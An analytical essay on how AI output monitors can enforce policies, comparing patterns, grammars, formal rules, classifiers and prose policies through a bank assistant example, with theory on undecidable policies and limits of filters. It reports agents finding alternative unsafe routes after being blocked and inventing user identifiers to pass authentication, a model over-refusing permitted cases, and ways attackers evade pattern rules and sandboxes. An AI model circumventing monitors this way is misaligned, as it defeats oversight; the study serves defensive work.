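With a three-day deadline, the complaint rule becomes a safety property, as the invoice rule did. A halting monitor still can't enforce it because, as Schneider points out, time keeps passing after the program stops. The monitor could enforce a limit measured in the program's own steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

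*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives a general theory of which policies a monitor can enforce, based on dividing actions into those the monitor can control and those it can only observe. The paper compares a rule that forbids any login for three time units after a failure with one that requires the system to deliver something within three time units of a request. The monitor can enforce the login rule because every violation is a login, which it can refuse. It can't enforce the delivery rule, because the violation happens when the clock ticks past the deadline and the monitor can't stop the clock.

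A halting monitor can exactly enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold. First, every violation must happen at an action the monitor can control. Second, an algorithm must be able to determine whether a finite run is the beginning of some permitted run. Third, the policy must permit doing nothing at the start.

R2 meets these conditions, because the violation is always a payment and the bank can refuse payments. The monitor can't prevent a customer from removing a payee, only observe it, but R2 allows removals. A slightly different rule, that no payment to a removed payee may be in progress, would not be enforceable, because the customer could break it by removing Bob while a payment to him was in progress.

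Basin and colleagues also asked whether software can test a policy for enforceability before anyone relies on it. The answer depends heavily on the language:

| Language of the policy | Can software test whether the policy is enforceable? |
|---|---|
| Finite automata, or linear temporal logic | Yes, though the test may take very long for large policies |
| Temporal logic with time limits | Yes, but the worst cases are harder still |
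| Automata with a stack, which can handle nesting | No algorithm works for every policy |

A more expressive language therefore has a drawback even when the policy someone writes in it is harmless. Ray finds a similar boundary when checking that a policy isn't trivial. An algorithm can do this for a restricted language that covers spending caps and revoked permissions, where the running totals can only rise. If the language allows two counters that can also go down, no algorithm can do this for every policy.

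### Why an exact monitor needs a decidable policy

These results classify policies on sequences of actions. For text, the central result is a theorem that Amer and colleagues published in November 2026. They assume that the model can produce every finite string, given some prompt and some random choices. The policy is a set *B* of forbidden strings. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if *B* is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always determines in finite time whether a string is in *B*.

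One direction is easy. If an algorithm decides *B*, the monitor can run it on each output and block the forbidden ones.

For the other direction, suppose somebody has an exact monitor. It takes a prompt and an output, and its verdicts are correct for any output the model could really give to that prompt. The following procedure uses it to classify any string *w*:

1. Go through all pairs of a prompt and a random seed in a fixed order, and run the model on each pair.
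2. Stop when the model outputs *w*. This must happen eventually, because the model can produce every string.
3. Give the monitor that prompt together with *w*, and return its verdict.

The procedure always finishes with the right answer, so it decides *B*. If *B* is undecidable, no such procedure can exist, so the exact monitor can't exist either.

Under the theorem, every monitor for an undecidable policy is also wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides *B*. So a sound monitor for such a policy must block infinitely many permitted strings. The same limit applies when the monitor is a language model. Randomness doesn't remove it either, because there is always some output that a randomized monitor has at least a 50% chance of getting wrong.

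The proof doesn't depend on the policy language. If an English policy and a formal one describe the same set of strings, either both have an exact monitor or neither does. But some languages restrict which sets a person can describe. In English, a bank could accidentally write a policy on text that no monitor could enforce exactly. It can't do so with regular expressions or context-free grammars, because they define only decidable sets.

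### Predicting a program and watching it run

A monitor can always decide whether an output contains a banned phrase, because an automaton can find the phrase in one pass, but it cannot always decide what a program in the output will do when run. Suppose the bank's assistant writes scripts that business customers run on their accounts, and the bank wants to block any script that would ever send money overseas. For any program M, the assistant could write a script that first runs M and then, if M finishes, sends £1 overseas. This script breaks the rule exactly when M finishes. A perfect checker of scripts could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

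Amer and colleagues prove more generally that any rule that judges programs only by the actions they perform is undecidable, unless it forbids all programs or none.

A monitor that sees every action as the script runs can stop the script when its next action would be an overseas payment. No overseas payment goes out, and scripts that never attempt one run without interference. The monitor therefore enforces the rule exactly, even though no checker could predict these payments from the script's text. Hamlen and colleagues show that checks made before a program runs can exactly enforce only decidable rules, while monitors can also enforce some undecidable ones.

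Checking a script in advance can still be worthwhile, because a monitor might stop it after nine of ten payments and leave the bank to reverse them. The bank could instead accept only scripts certain to finish within, say, 1,000 steps, and test each in a simulation. This would reject some harmless long scripts, but the rule would be decidable for the rest.

To enforce a policy exactly, a monitor must also see every way of performing the forbidden action. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and a rule about sending has to cover them all. An agent might make a single tool call to run a script that then makes several payments. *ActPlane* (2026) argues that many policies for agents concern the order of events or the flow of data, which monitors on tool calls can't see. It enforces such policies in the operating system instead.

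The assistant breaks R3, the ban on personalised investment advice, by sending the message, so the monitor has to classify the message itself rather than wait for a later action. Amer and colleagues prove that no exact monitor can identify messages that lead their recipient to a harmful action, but only for an imaginary recipient who can carry out any program perfectly. The theorem doesn't show that R3 is undecidable, and Amer and colleagues say that it is not a theorem about persuasion.

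R3's more basic problem is that nobody has specified exactly which replies it forbids. The bank could define a violation as any reply that a panel of three compliance officers would vote to block, but the monitor would still have to predict the vote.

### Limits on length, and errors that never come up

The theorem doesn't apply to real assistants, because they have a maximum reply length and so can't produce every string. The limit also makes the set of forbidden replies finite and therefore decidable, since the monitor could in principle look up each reply in a table.

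A length limit removes the proof of impossibility, but it doesn't give the bank a way to build the monitor. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per reply can produce 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different replies of that length, far too many to list in a table. Somebody would also have to fill in the table correctly, and Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can construct the right checker for every length limit. They add that a practical exact monitor might still exist for a particular system.

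The theorem also sets no minimum on the average error. It counts strings, and nearly all strings will never reach a customer. For any pattern of use, some finite list of outputs covers all but a tiny share of the traffic. A monitor that passes only the permitted outputs on that list would be sound, and with a long enough list it could wrongly block as small a share of the traffic as the bank liked.

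For example, if 1,000 distinct replies made up 99.5% of the assistant's traffic, the compliance department could read them all, and the monitor would wrongly block at most 0.5% of replies. Replies about opening hours might be that repetitive, but conversations about somebody's savings are not. The calculation also assumes ordinary use, but an attacker can search for rare outputs.

### Monitors that would take too long

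An exact monitor may exist and still be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that must run in a reasonable time. Its results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, mainly that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a way to hide a message quickly so that recovering it takes a long computation.

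There is a proof that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Only the model has enough time to recover what the prompt hides. This matters because companies usually want a filter that needs less compute than the model it protects.

The result for outputs is stronger in one respect, because it covers filters that run longer than the model. Ball and colleagues show that, given a harmless model, there can be a second model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones.

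These proofs show that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models behave in a contrived way. But they argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. In 2016, for instance, an attacker used a weakness that had seemed purely theoretical to steal over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

The result for outputs also matters only where harm is hard to recognise. Where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build, according to the paper. The argument therefore does not apply to R1 and R2. It probably does not apply to R3 either, since customers have to be able to recognise a recommendation for it to count as one. In the paper's own example, which is closer to the rule on equal treatment, an AI writes a complicated plan to cut a business's costs that subtly leads the business to exclude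 clients with certain characteristics.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that judgement has to be part of the model itself. Their theorems support this as a warning against relying on a filter meant to work for every model. But they don't show that it's impossible to build a filter for one particular model, which is what a bank needs. They also don't directly cover probes that use the model's own activations.

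### What changes when the monitor has to guess

Many rules are exact except for one fact that a fallible model has to supply. Ray uses an assistant that must not email personal data to an unapproved recipient, exceed a daily limit on transfers to any one person, or send anything after the user revokes its access. A gate can enforce the transfer limit and the revocation rule exactly. It could enforce the personal data rule exactly only if it could recognise personal data perfectly.

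When the label can be wrong, the monitor has to trade misses against false positives. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics that gives the lowest possible false positive rate for each miss rate, given the information the monitor has. Combining monitors that use the same information cannot lower this limit.

Suppose the assistant answers "Yes" 100 times in a day, 30 times to "Should I buy this fund?" and 70 times to "Are you open on Saturday?" A monitor that receives only the reply cannot tell these answers apart. Blocking all of them causes 70 unnecessary blocks, passing all of them misses 30 violations, and blocking a random half causes about 35 unnecessary blocks and misses about 15 violations. Rewriting the policy in a better language would not reduce these errors, but giving the monitor the question could remove nearly all of them.

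This supports both sides of the original disagreement. A monitor's information limits what it can enforce, and a more expressive language can't raise that limit. But most monitors probably fall well short of it, and a policy that explains an exception clearly may bring them closer.

The limit also assumes that blocking one action doesn't affect the next. An agent that can't make a payment may try another way, so error rates measured on recorded runs may not hold once the monitor starts to intervene. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one, and made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. It also finds that run-time monitors give guarantees for only the next step or the next few. Methods that analyse longer plans in advance can check more complex rules, but on realistic tasks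 they run into too many possible states.

### The three rules in five languages

In the table, "exact" means that the monitor enforces the rule as written, so a card number spelled out in words doesn't count as a miss if the rule covers only digits. Exact enforcement also requires a monitor that sees every relevant output and can stop it.

| Language | R1: card numbers | R2: unapproved payees | R3: personalised investment advice |
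|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Exact, with ordinary code for the checksum | Exact if other software keeps the list of payees | Approximate |
| Grammars | Exact, though the model can satisfy the rule by adding a digit | Exact if other software keeps the list of payees | Not expressible in free text |
| Formal specifications | Exact if a pattern and checksum supply the label | Exact if the bank records every approval and removal | Not expressible without a labeller, approximate with one |
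| Trained classifiers | Approximate | Approximate, and only with the record of approvals | Approximate |
| Plain prose | Approximate | Approximate, and only with the record of approvals | Approximate |

The exact entries are more useful when more of a company's rules resemble R1 and R2. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* examined the rules in three benchmarks for agents, including one on customer service and one on medical records. Conventional software checks could enforce 74% of the rules, and 95% of those (about 70% of all the rules) needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of tool calls. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Adding the checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

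The 74% is probably too high for a bank. The same study reviewed 80 benchmarks on agent security and safety and found that 85% of them state no rule precise enough to verify. The three benchmarks it analysed further were among the exceptions, so their rules were already carefully written. A bank's rulebook also covers what staff may say to customers, and many of those rules will resemble R3.

Researchers could get better evidence by classifying the complete rulebooks of several companies, including the vague rules, and weighting each rule by the harm its violations have caused. If most of the harm came from actions such as payments, exact enforcement would matter a lot, even if most of the rules were about what agents say. Researchers could also write the same rules in each policy language, give every monitor the same information, and compare how many violations each one misses at the same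 false positive rate. They would need to test live agents that can try again after a block. If a model that reads the policy then caught every unapproved payment in millions of attempts, a bank might reasonably care less about a proof.

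## How far the written rule departs from the behaviour intended

Exact enforcement guarantees only that the monitor follows the rule as written. A bank could enforce R2, the ban on paying unapproved payees, perfectly and still pay people its customers no longer want to pay. Supporters of formal rules argue that precision helps with this problem, because writing a formula forces the bank to answer questions it could leave open in English. Those who favour prose argue that the monitor will repeat any mistake in a precise rule every time, while a reader with some idea of the rule's purpose might notice that something is wrong.

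Part of the disagreement comes from treating three kinds of error as one:

| Error | What goes wrong | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting error | The written policy doesn't match its purpose | Approvals never expire, so the assistant pays a builder the customer approved in 2019 and has since fallen out with |
| Application error | The verdict doesn't match the written policy | A model flags "Fraudsters target people like you", which the policy lists as safe |
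| Missing fact | The monitor never receives something the verdict depends on | The customer removed a payee by phone, and the call centre hasn't recorded it |

A formula prevents nearly all application errors when it is given the right facts, but no policy language can supply those facts. The dispute is therefore mostly about drafting errors, and about how many application errors the bank should accept to avoid them.

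### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers debated the scope of written rules long before chatbots existed. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart used the example to argue that a rule has a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones.

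Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that the words alone don't settle even the clear cases. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but people who wanted a safe and quiet park probably didn't object to memorials.

The bank will face both problems. Suppose Bob's own bank closes his branch and gives him a new account number. It is unclear whether he is still the payee the customer approved. The formula for R2 immediately treats him as a new payee, but only because somebody defined a payee as an account number, probably without thinking about branch closures. R1, the ban on card numbers, raises the same problem as Fuller's truck. The assistant might explain a common scam and quote a made-up card number that happens to pass the checksum. A pattern would block the explanation.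 A model that let it through would violate R1 as written but serve its purpose.

Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he points out that lawmakers can't give every person separate directions, so they have to refer to general classes of people and acts and rely on others to recognise the instances. A bank can't read every reply in advance, so it has to rely on general terms too. Writing the rule in logic doesn't remove this problem, because a labeller still has to decide what counts as a *payee* or as *advice*.

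### Deciding in advance or case by case

An author who expects unforeseen cases can leave part of the decision until those cases arise. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) calls a law a rule if its content is set before people act, and a standard if its content is set afterwards, when somebody decides the case. "Do not exceed 30 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow treats detail as a separate question, since either kind can be simple or elaborate.

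The choice depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Let *F* be the cost of working out a rule, *r* the cost of applying it to one case, *s* the cost of deciding one case under a standard, and *n* the number of cases. The rule is cheaper if:

```
F + n·r < n·s,   that is, if   n > F / (s − r)
```

Suppose the bank is unsure whether its assistant may tell customers which fund has the lowest fees. Working out a rule would take £2,000 of staff time, and applying it would cost almost nothing. Having a compliance officer decide each time would cost £20 per reply. The rule pays for itself after 100 replies, so the bank should write it if customers ask every day, but not if they ask twice a year.

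Policy-reading models change this calculation because they decide a case for a fraction of a penny, so the main cost of deciding later is the cost of wrong decisions. If a wrong verdict costs the bank £50 on average, and the model is wrong on 2% more cases than a rule would be, the model costs an extra £1 per case. The rule now needs 2,000 cases to pay for itself. Cheap models therefore favour standards for more questions than Kaplow could have expected in 1992, though the 2% is invented and the result depends entirely on it.

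### A word list that outlived its purpose

The best-known drafting error in this field involves a borrowed word list. To remove offensive material from C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, its creators deleted every page that contained any word on the list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

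The word list may have worked well for suggestions, because they are short and losing one barely affects the user. Suppose a listed word appears innocently once in every 5,000 words. A five-word suggestion has a 0.1% chance of containing one, but a 1,000-word page has an 18% chance. Applying the unchanged list to whole pages therefore made it a very different policy.

Dodge and colleagues examined 100,000 of the deleted pages and sorted them into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample the researchers read, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

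The word list removed 42% of the pages that a statistical model trained on tweets classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English. The model's dialect estimates are rough, but their errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The list also left in hateful writing that used none of the listed words.

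Later research suggests that the problem persisted after C4. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that newer open training collections often under-represent and misrepresent African American Language. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful text, but they also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

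These filters clean training data, so the percentages don't apply to a bank's replies, but a bank can easily make the same mistake. A bank that downloads a list of "financial advice" phrases also adopts decisions somebody made for another product, where a wrong block may have done much less harm.

### Several translations of one sentence

Formal rules usually begin as prose too. Alamdari and colleagues expect companies to state most of their requirements in ordinary language, and envisage software translating many of them into temporal logic. One of their examples is an instruction to a shop's assistant not to ship a product until after payment is confirmed. It looks like an easy sentence to translate, but at least three formulas are plausible:

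```
A:  ¬ship U paid
B:  ¬ship W paid
C:  always, for every order o:  ship(o) → ONCE paid(o)
```

Only A requires the customer to pay eventually, and only C ties each shipment to its own order. Each goes wrong somewhere:

| What happens | A | B | C | What the shop wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer leaves without buying anything | Never satisfied | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The customer pays for order 1, and the assistant ships orders 1 and 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
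| The customer pays for order 1 and gets a refund, and the assistant ships it anyway | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

A program could apply any of these formulas correctly, but the shop needs a fourth one, which requires that nobody has refunded the order since the customer paid. A compliance officer who can't read logic would be unlikely to notice this from the formulas, but could fill in the last column of the table in a minute.

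The English sentence doesn't cover refunds, but a sensible reader would probably refuse to ship a refunded order without needing a rule. The formulas get this case wrong, but software can find the error. A program can compare two candidate formulas and show the shop a short sequence of events on which they disagree, so the shop can choose the verdict it wants.

This also means that researchers should measure a translation by how often it gives the owner's verdict on sequences of events that the translator hasn't seen. Scoring its resemblance to a reference formula can mislead. Formulas A and B would be rated as nearly the same because they differ by one symbol, and two formulas that look quite different can mean exactly the same thing.

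### One security policy written three ways

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares policy languages more directly than most papers do. Its system decides whether an AI agent may install a third-party tool. Ravindran and Deochake wrote the same intended policy as logic rules, as heuristics (risk scores and thresholds in ordinary code) and as instructions to a model, gpt-oss-120b. All three received the same facts about each tool and had to return the same kinds of verdict.

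The test used 16 tools. Eight were harmless, and eight were malicious variants that kept a harmless tool's description and normal functions but also did something like stealing data. The researchers added evidence in four steps. Each cell gives the number of malicious tools rejected, then the number of harmless tools rejected:

| Evidence available | Logic rules | Heuristics | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
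| The tool's description | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Also its calls to the operating system | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Also its effects in a test run | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Also its source code | 7, 2 | 8, 5 | 7, 2 |

With the first three kinds of evidence, all three versions of the policy reached their best result, an accuracy of 88% and an F1 of 0.86, so the wording made no difference to the overall scores. Changing the evidence made a large difference. With only a description, no version did better than guessing, because the malicious tools had copied their descriptions from harmless ones. Better drafting couldn't have supplied the missing information.

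The last row is more surprising because more evidence made the results worse. The source code showed that some harmless tools could run commands or capture the screen. The logic rules and the model both rejected a harmless tool for controlling a terminal, which needs such abilities to work. The policy treated dangerous abilities as a sign of malice, which became less reliable as the monitor received more evidence. Ravindran and Deochake call the rejection defensible under a cautious policy, but it is a mistake according to their own labels.

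The accuracy figures also don't reflect restrictions on harmless tools, because the scoring counts "admit with restrictions" as admission. At the 88% step, the logic rules had placed restrictions on all eight harmless tools, which their users might not consider a success. And with 16 tools, a single verdict changes the accuracy by more than six points.

A second test covered 20 situations in which an agent tried to use tools for a particular task. In one, it read records from a database and then updated a project on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Each step was acceptable alone, but together they could send private records to an outside service. All three versions judged all 20 correctly. Because the researchers had designed the situations together with the rules, the result shows that each version implemented the policy, but not that the policy would handle new situations.

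Removing the explicit rules from the model's instructions, including those on risky combinations, while leaving the facts unchanged reduced its accuracy to 75%. The published scores imply that only six of the 20 situations were permitted, and the model now blocked four of them. Without the rules, it mostly defaulted to refusing rather than inferring their purpose, as supporters of prose policies hope a model will. Removing the rules on combinations from the heuristics had the opposite effect, letting through four forbidden combinations and blocking nothing extra.

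The work each approach requires fits Kaplow's distinction well. Ravindran and Deochake found that running the logic rules took negligible computation, and that most of the effort went into choosing the vocabulary, writing the rules and adding exceptions. The model needed about 2,700 input tokens for each decision about a task. They also warn that a deterministic policy isn't necessarily correct.

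### When labellers disagree

A classifier learns its policy from people's verdicts, which helps only if those people agree. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, had two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the web and decide whether to remove each from a training collection. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, which sounds reassuring. But both of them kept most sentences, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

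```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

The researchers report a kappa of 0.46, which implies a chance agreement of about 72%. If both students removed sentences equally often, each removed about 83, and together they removed about 121 different sentences but agreed on only 46 of them. They agreed mostly on what to keep, but a bank training a classifier for R3, the ban on personalised investment advice, cares at least as much about what to block.

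Some of the disagreement seems to come from the purpose itself. In the annotations, an advertisement for webcam performers is marked for removal because it objectified sex workers, while one for escorts is marked to be kept because removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. Both reasons are understandable, and more careful labelling wouldn't determine which should take priority.

A classifier's score doesn't show when labellers disagree. If half of them would block a reply and half would pass it, training pushes its score towards 0.5. A reply that everyone finds slightly doubtful could get the same score. The threshold then decides both cases, and nobody has to say which labellers were right. The bank could instead keep every labeller's verdict, find the replies on which they disagreed, and settle those before training.

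Stranisci and colleagues also tested whether trained guardrails avoid the problems of word lists. They ran the C4 list and three guardrail models on sentences that at least one of four older filters had flagged:

| System | Mentions of men flagged | Mentions of women flagged | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
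| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The C4 list was one of the four filters, so these figures are far higher than they would be for ordinary sentences. Sentences about different groups may also have entered the set for different reasons. Still, the guardrails skew in the same direction as the list, and two of them agreed with it moderately (kappa about 0.5). A classifier that replaces a list may therefore still repeat the list's mistakes.

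The students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the guardrails flagged. This figure is not the guardrails' error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and because the students and the guardrails applied different policies. The researchers asked the students to weigh the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, whereas the guardrails classified messages as safe or unsafe under their developers' categories.

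### Different readings of the same prose

Writing a policy in prose avoids the labelling, but models can still disagree about whether a reply complies with it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85%.

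The adaptation probably made the disagreement worse. The original principles are used to judge which of two replies better supports values such as freedom and equality, whereas the adapted rules require every reply to support them. Comparing two replies on that basis is easy, but deciding whether a cake recipe complies is much harder. Changing a comparison into a requirement is itself a drafting change, and R3 is at least clearer about when it applies.

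He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy. If *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who return verdict *y*, the entropy is:

```
D = − sum over y of P(y) · log2 P(y)
```

The disagreement score is 0 when five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. The researchers tried two ways of lowering it, one of which was to tell every model to read the rules using principles that lawyers apply to statutes, such as reading the words narrowly. Disagreement was at or near its highest without such guidance for all five rules tested, but which guidance helped most depended on the rule. For R3, the bank might instruct the model to read "recommendation" broadly enough to cover hints.

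The other way was to have software rewrite the rule until different readings agreed. This worked well by the researchers' measure. For a rule about "overall threats to humanity", average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The readings all came from one model following 12 different reading instructions, so the drop might be smaller among separate models.

Rewording a rule can increase agreement without bringing the rule closer to its purpose. Among the wordings tested, a requirement to "discourage and oppose" torture had an entropy of 0.265, and a requirement not to "promote or condone" it had 0.027. A cake recipe easily satisfies the second requirement but arguably fails the first. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewordings saw no substantial change of meaning, but these two wordings require different things. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match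 with the author's intent. A bank could get almost perfect agreement on R3 by changing it to "never mention a fund", but customers would get no answers about the funds they already own.

The layout of a policy, as well as its meaning, affects how accurately a model applies it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, used GPT-4o mini to sort users' playlist requests into categories such as hate and self-harm. It tested the policy in several styles with much the same content. The model was most accurate with a version that had sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one.

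Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, scored almost the same, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but produced different verdicts on some of the same requests. If two prompts each get 210 of 1,000 items wrong, the errors might be on the same 210 items or on two entirely separate sets of 210. A bank that changed its prompt's punctuation and checked only the overall score could therefore change the outcome for hundreds of customers without noticing. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models may be more consistent, but the bank can easily test this by comparing verdicts item by item.

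Writing a policy in prose can also lead people to change its purpose to fit the text. Palla and colleagues worry that companies will come to prefer whichever rules a model handles well. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, raise a similar concern about online communities, whose members may end up rewording their guidelines so that an AI doesn't misread them. A monitor's measured accuracy could then rise while the policy moved away from what people wanted. Users of other policy languages face the same pressure, for example from AWS's character limit for topics.

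Accuracy scores such as gpt-oss-safeguard's 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test can't show whether the policies themselves are good.

### Repairing a rule after it fails

Supporters of any policy language can reply that a first draft shouldn't be expected to be right. Authors usually correct a rule by adding an exclusion, such as a line permitting general warnings about risk. Exclusions help both prose policies and classifiers, and Anthropic's classifiers resisted jailbreaks better when their training included harmless categories. However, authors can exclude only the cases that somebody has thought of.

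Test cases reveal some of the other gaps between the written rule and the intended behaviour. Palla and colleagues recommend libraries of difficult real examples, such as satire or regional references, to show where a policy is too crude. For R3, the bank could collect replies that its officers disagreed about. It should withhold some of them from whoever edits the policy, because an editor can make any policy fit the examples they have seen.

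Courts also follow their earlier decisions. Once a judge has allowed the war memorial, the next town that wants to put a truck on a pedestal knows how the rule applies. He and colleagues point out that AI developers who train models on written principles generally lack such safeguards. A bank could record each hard case with the verdict and the reason, then add it to the policy. Each case would become a new condition in a formula, a set of labelled examples in a classifier, or another line under "examples" in a prose policy. After a few hundred cases the prose version would be long and full of exceptions, and gpt-oss-safeguard handled such policies badly. The bank could have software retrieve only the most relevant precedents for each reply, though it might retrieve the wrong ones.

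Mistakes in a precise rule are easier to correct. If a formula wrongly allows a refunded order to ship, it will do so every time, so the shop can reproduce the mistake, correct it and know that it won't return. A model might refuse the same order one day and allow it the next. The formula's mistake persists only if nobody finds it or nobody has permission to change the rule.

Some of a monitor's mistakes are hard to find because blocking a reply can also remove the evidence that the block was wrong. Amer and colleagues warn that a restriction can suppress the warning that would have exposed a flaw in it. If the R3 monitor blocks a general warning about risk, the customer never learns that there was one, and so doesn't complain. They also reject the idea that blocking too much is always the safe mistake, since withholding a warning can also do harm. A bank that revised its policy only after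 complaints would miss the errors customers can't see, so it should have people review random samples of both blocked and passed replies.

### One policy, every language, fresh cases

Most of this evidence can't settle the dispute, because each study tests a different policy and usually only one or two languages. ToolGuardian comes closest, but its authors wrote the policy, the rules and the test situations themselves. A better experiment would start with people who own a real policy, such as a bank's compliance department, and run as follows:

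1. The owners explain the intended policy to separate teams. Each team writes it in one language, with the same number of hours and the same practice cases.
2. The teams hand in their policies. Only then do the researchers collect new cases from live use.
3. Several owners decide each new case independently, with all the relevant facts and without seeing any monitor's verdict. The researchers record where they disagree.
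4. Every monitor judges the same cases with the same information.
5. The teams revise their policies, and the researchers repeat the test on another set of new cases.

The researchers could also separate the three kinds of error. They could ask careful readers who had never met the owners to judge the cases using only the written policy and all the facts. Where these readers disagree with the owners, the drafting is probably at fault. Where a monitor disagrees with the readers, it has either misapplied the policy or lacked a fact, and giving it all the facts would show which. A classifier has no written policy, so that team's readers would have to work from the labelled examples.

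The test would need to be much larger than ToolGuardian's. With 400 forbidden cases, a measured miss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The test should also include many cases like the memorial truck, which clearly fall under a rule's wording but outside its purpose. If the formal rules failed on many of those and the models didn't, supporters of prose would have good evidence for their main argument. If the formal rules did as well as the models after one round of revision, and the models' verdicts kept changing, a bank would have a good reason to pay for the extra drafting.

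## How each kind of policy holds up against people trying to get round it

A monitor that works on ordinary traffic may fail against someone trying to beat it. Most customers aren't looking for wordings that the monitor for R3, the ban on personalised investment advice, would miss, but an attacker will keep trying different wordings until one works.

Supporters of fixed rules, such as patterns, grammars and formulas, accept that these have gaps, but argue that the bank can find the gaps in advance and knows exactly what the rules will stop. Supporters of classifiers and policy-reading models reply that a model might stop an attack that a fixed rule misses because the rule's author didn't think of it.

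*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes strengths and weaknesses in both fixed rules and models. A fixed rule, such as one that blocks every purchase above $500, is easy to test and limits the damage even if an attacker has taken over the agent's reasoning. But a simple rule can't distinguish an email that summarises a document for the user from one that leaks it. Models can use the context and make attacks harder, although new attacks can still fool them in unpredictable ways. Google uses both, and considers models inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

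A classifier is unpredictable in the sense that nobody can read its weights and list the texts it will miss. If the weights are fixed, it still gives the same text the same score every time, so it can be as repeatable as a pattern. The bank can often list the texts a pattern will miss, but so can an attacker who knows the pattern, without sending any message the bank might notice. To probe a private classifier, the attacker has to experiment on the live system, where the bank can log the attempts and suspend the account. The bank loses this advantage if it uses a classifier that anyone can download.

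### What an attacker can still change

Patterns constrain only characters, so people can usually get round them by expressing the same thing in different characters. Anthropic warns that a rule denying a command "isn't a security boundary around the program", and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls automatic approval of commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". The maker of the coding tool Cursor said in 2025 that it did not consider the tool's list of allowed commands "a security control".

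Anthropic and Microsoft recommend sandboxing, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach. A sandbox is also a fixed rule, but it applies to what a command does, so rewording the command doesn't help the attacker. The sandbox still has to cover every route an attacker could take. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, turning on the sandbox in its code editor doesn't block outgoing network access by default, and the editor's built-in tools run outside the sandbox.

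A grammar restricts the form of an output but leaves open any content that fits the form. An attacker who can't make the bank's assistant name an unapproved payee may still influence the amount, the choice among approved payees and anything in a free-text field. Amer and colleagues similarly note that restricting the format of programs doesn't make their behaviour decidable unless it also limits what they can compute. A grammar for well-formed scripts therefore does little to control what the scripts do to an account.

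People can get round a formal rule by falsifying the facts it relies on. For example, the formula for R2, which bans payments to unapproved payees, will permit a payment after a forged approval.

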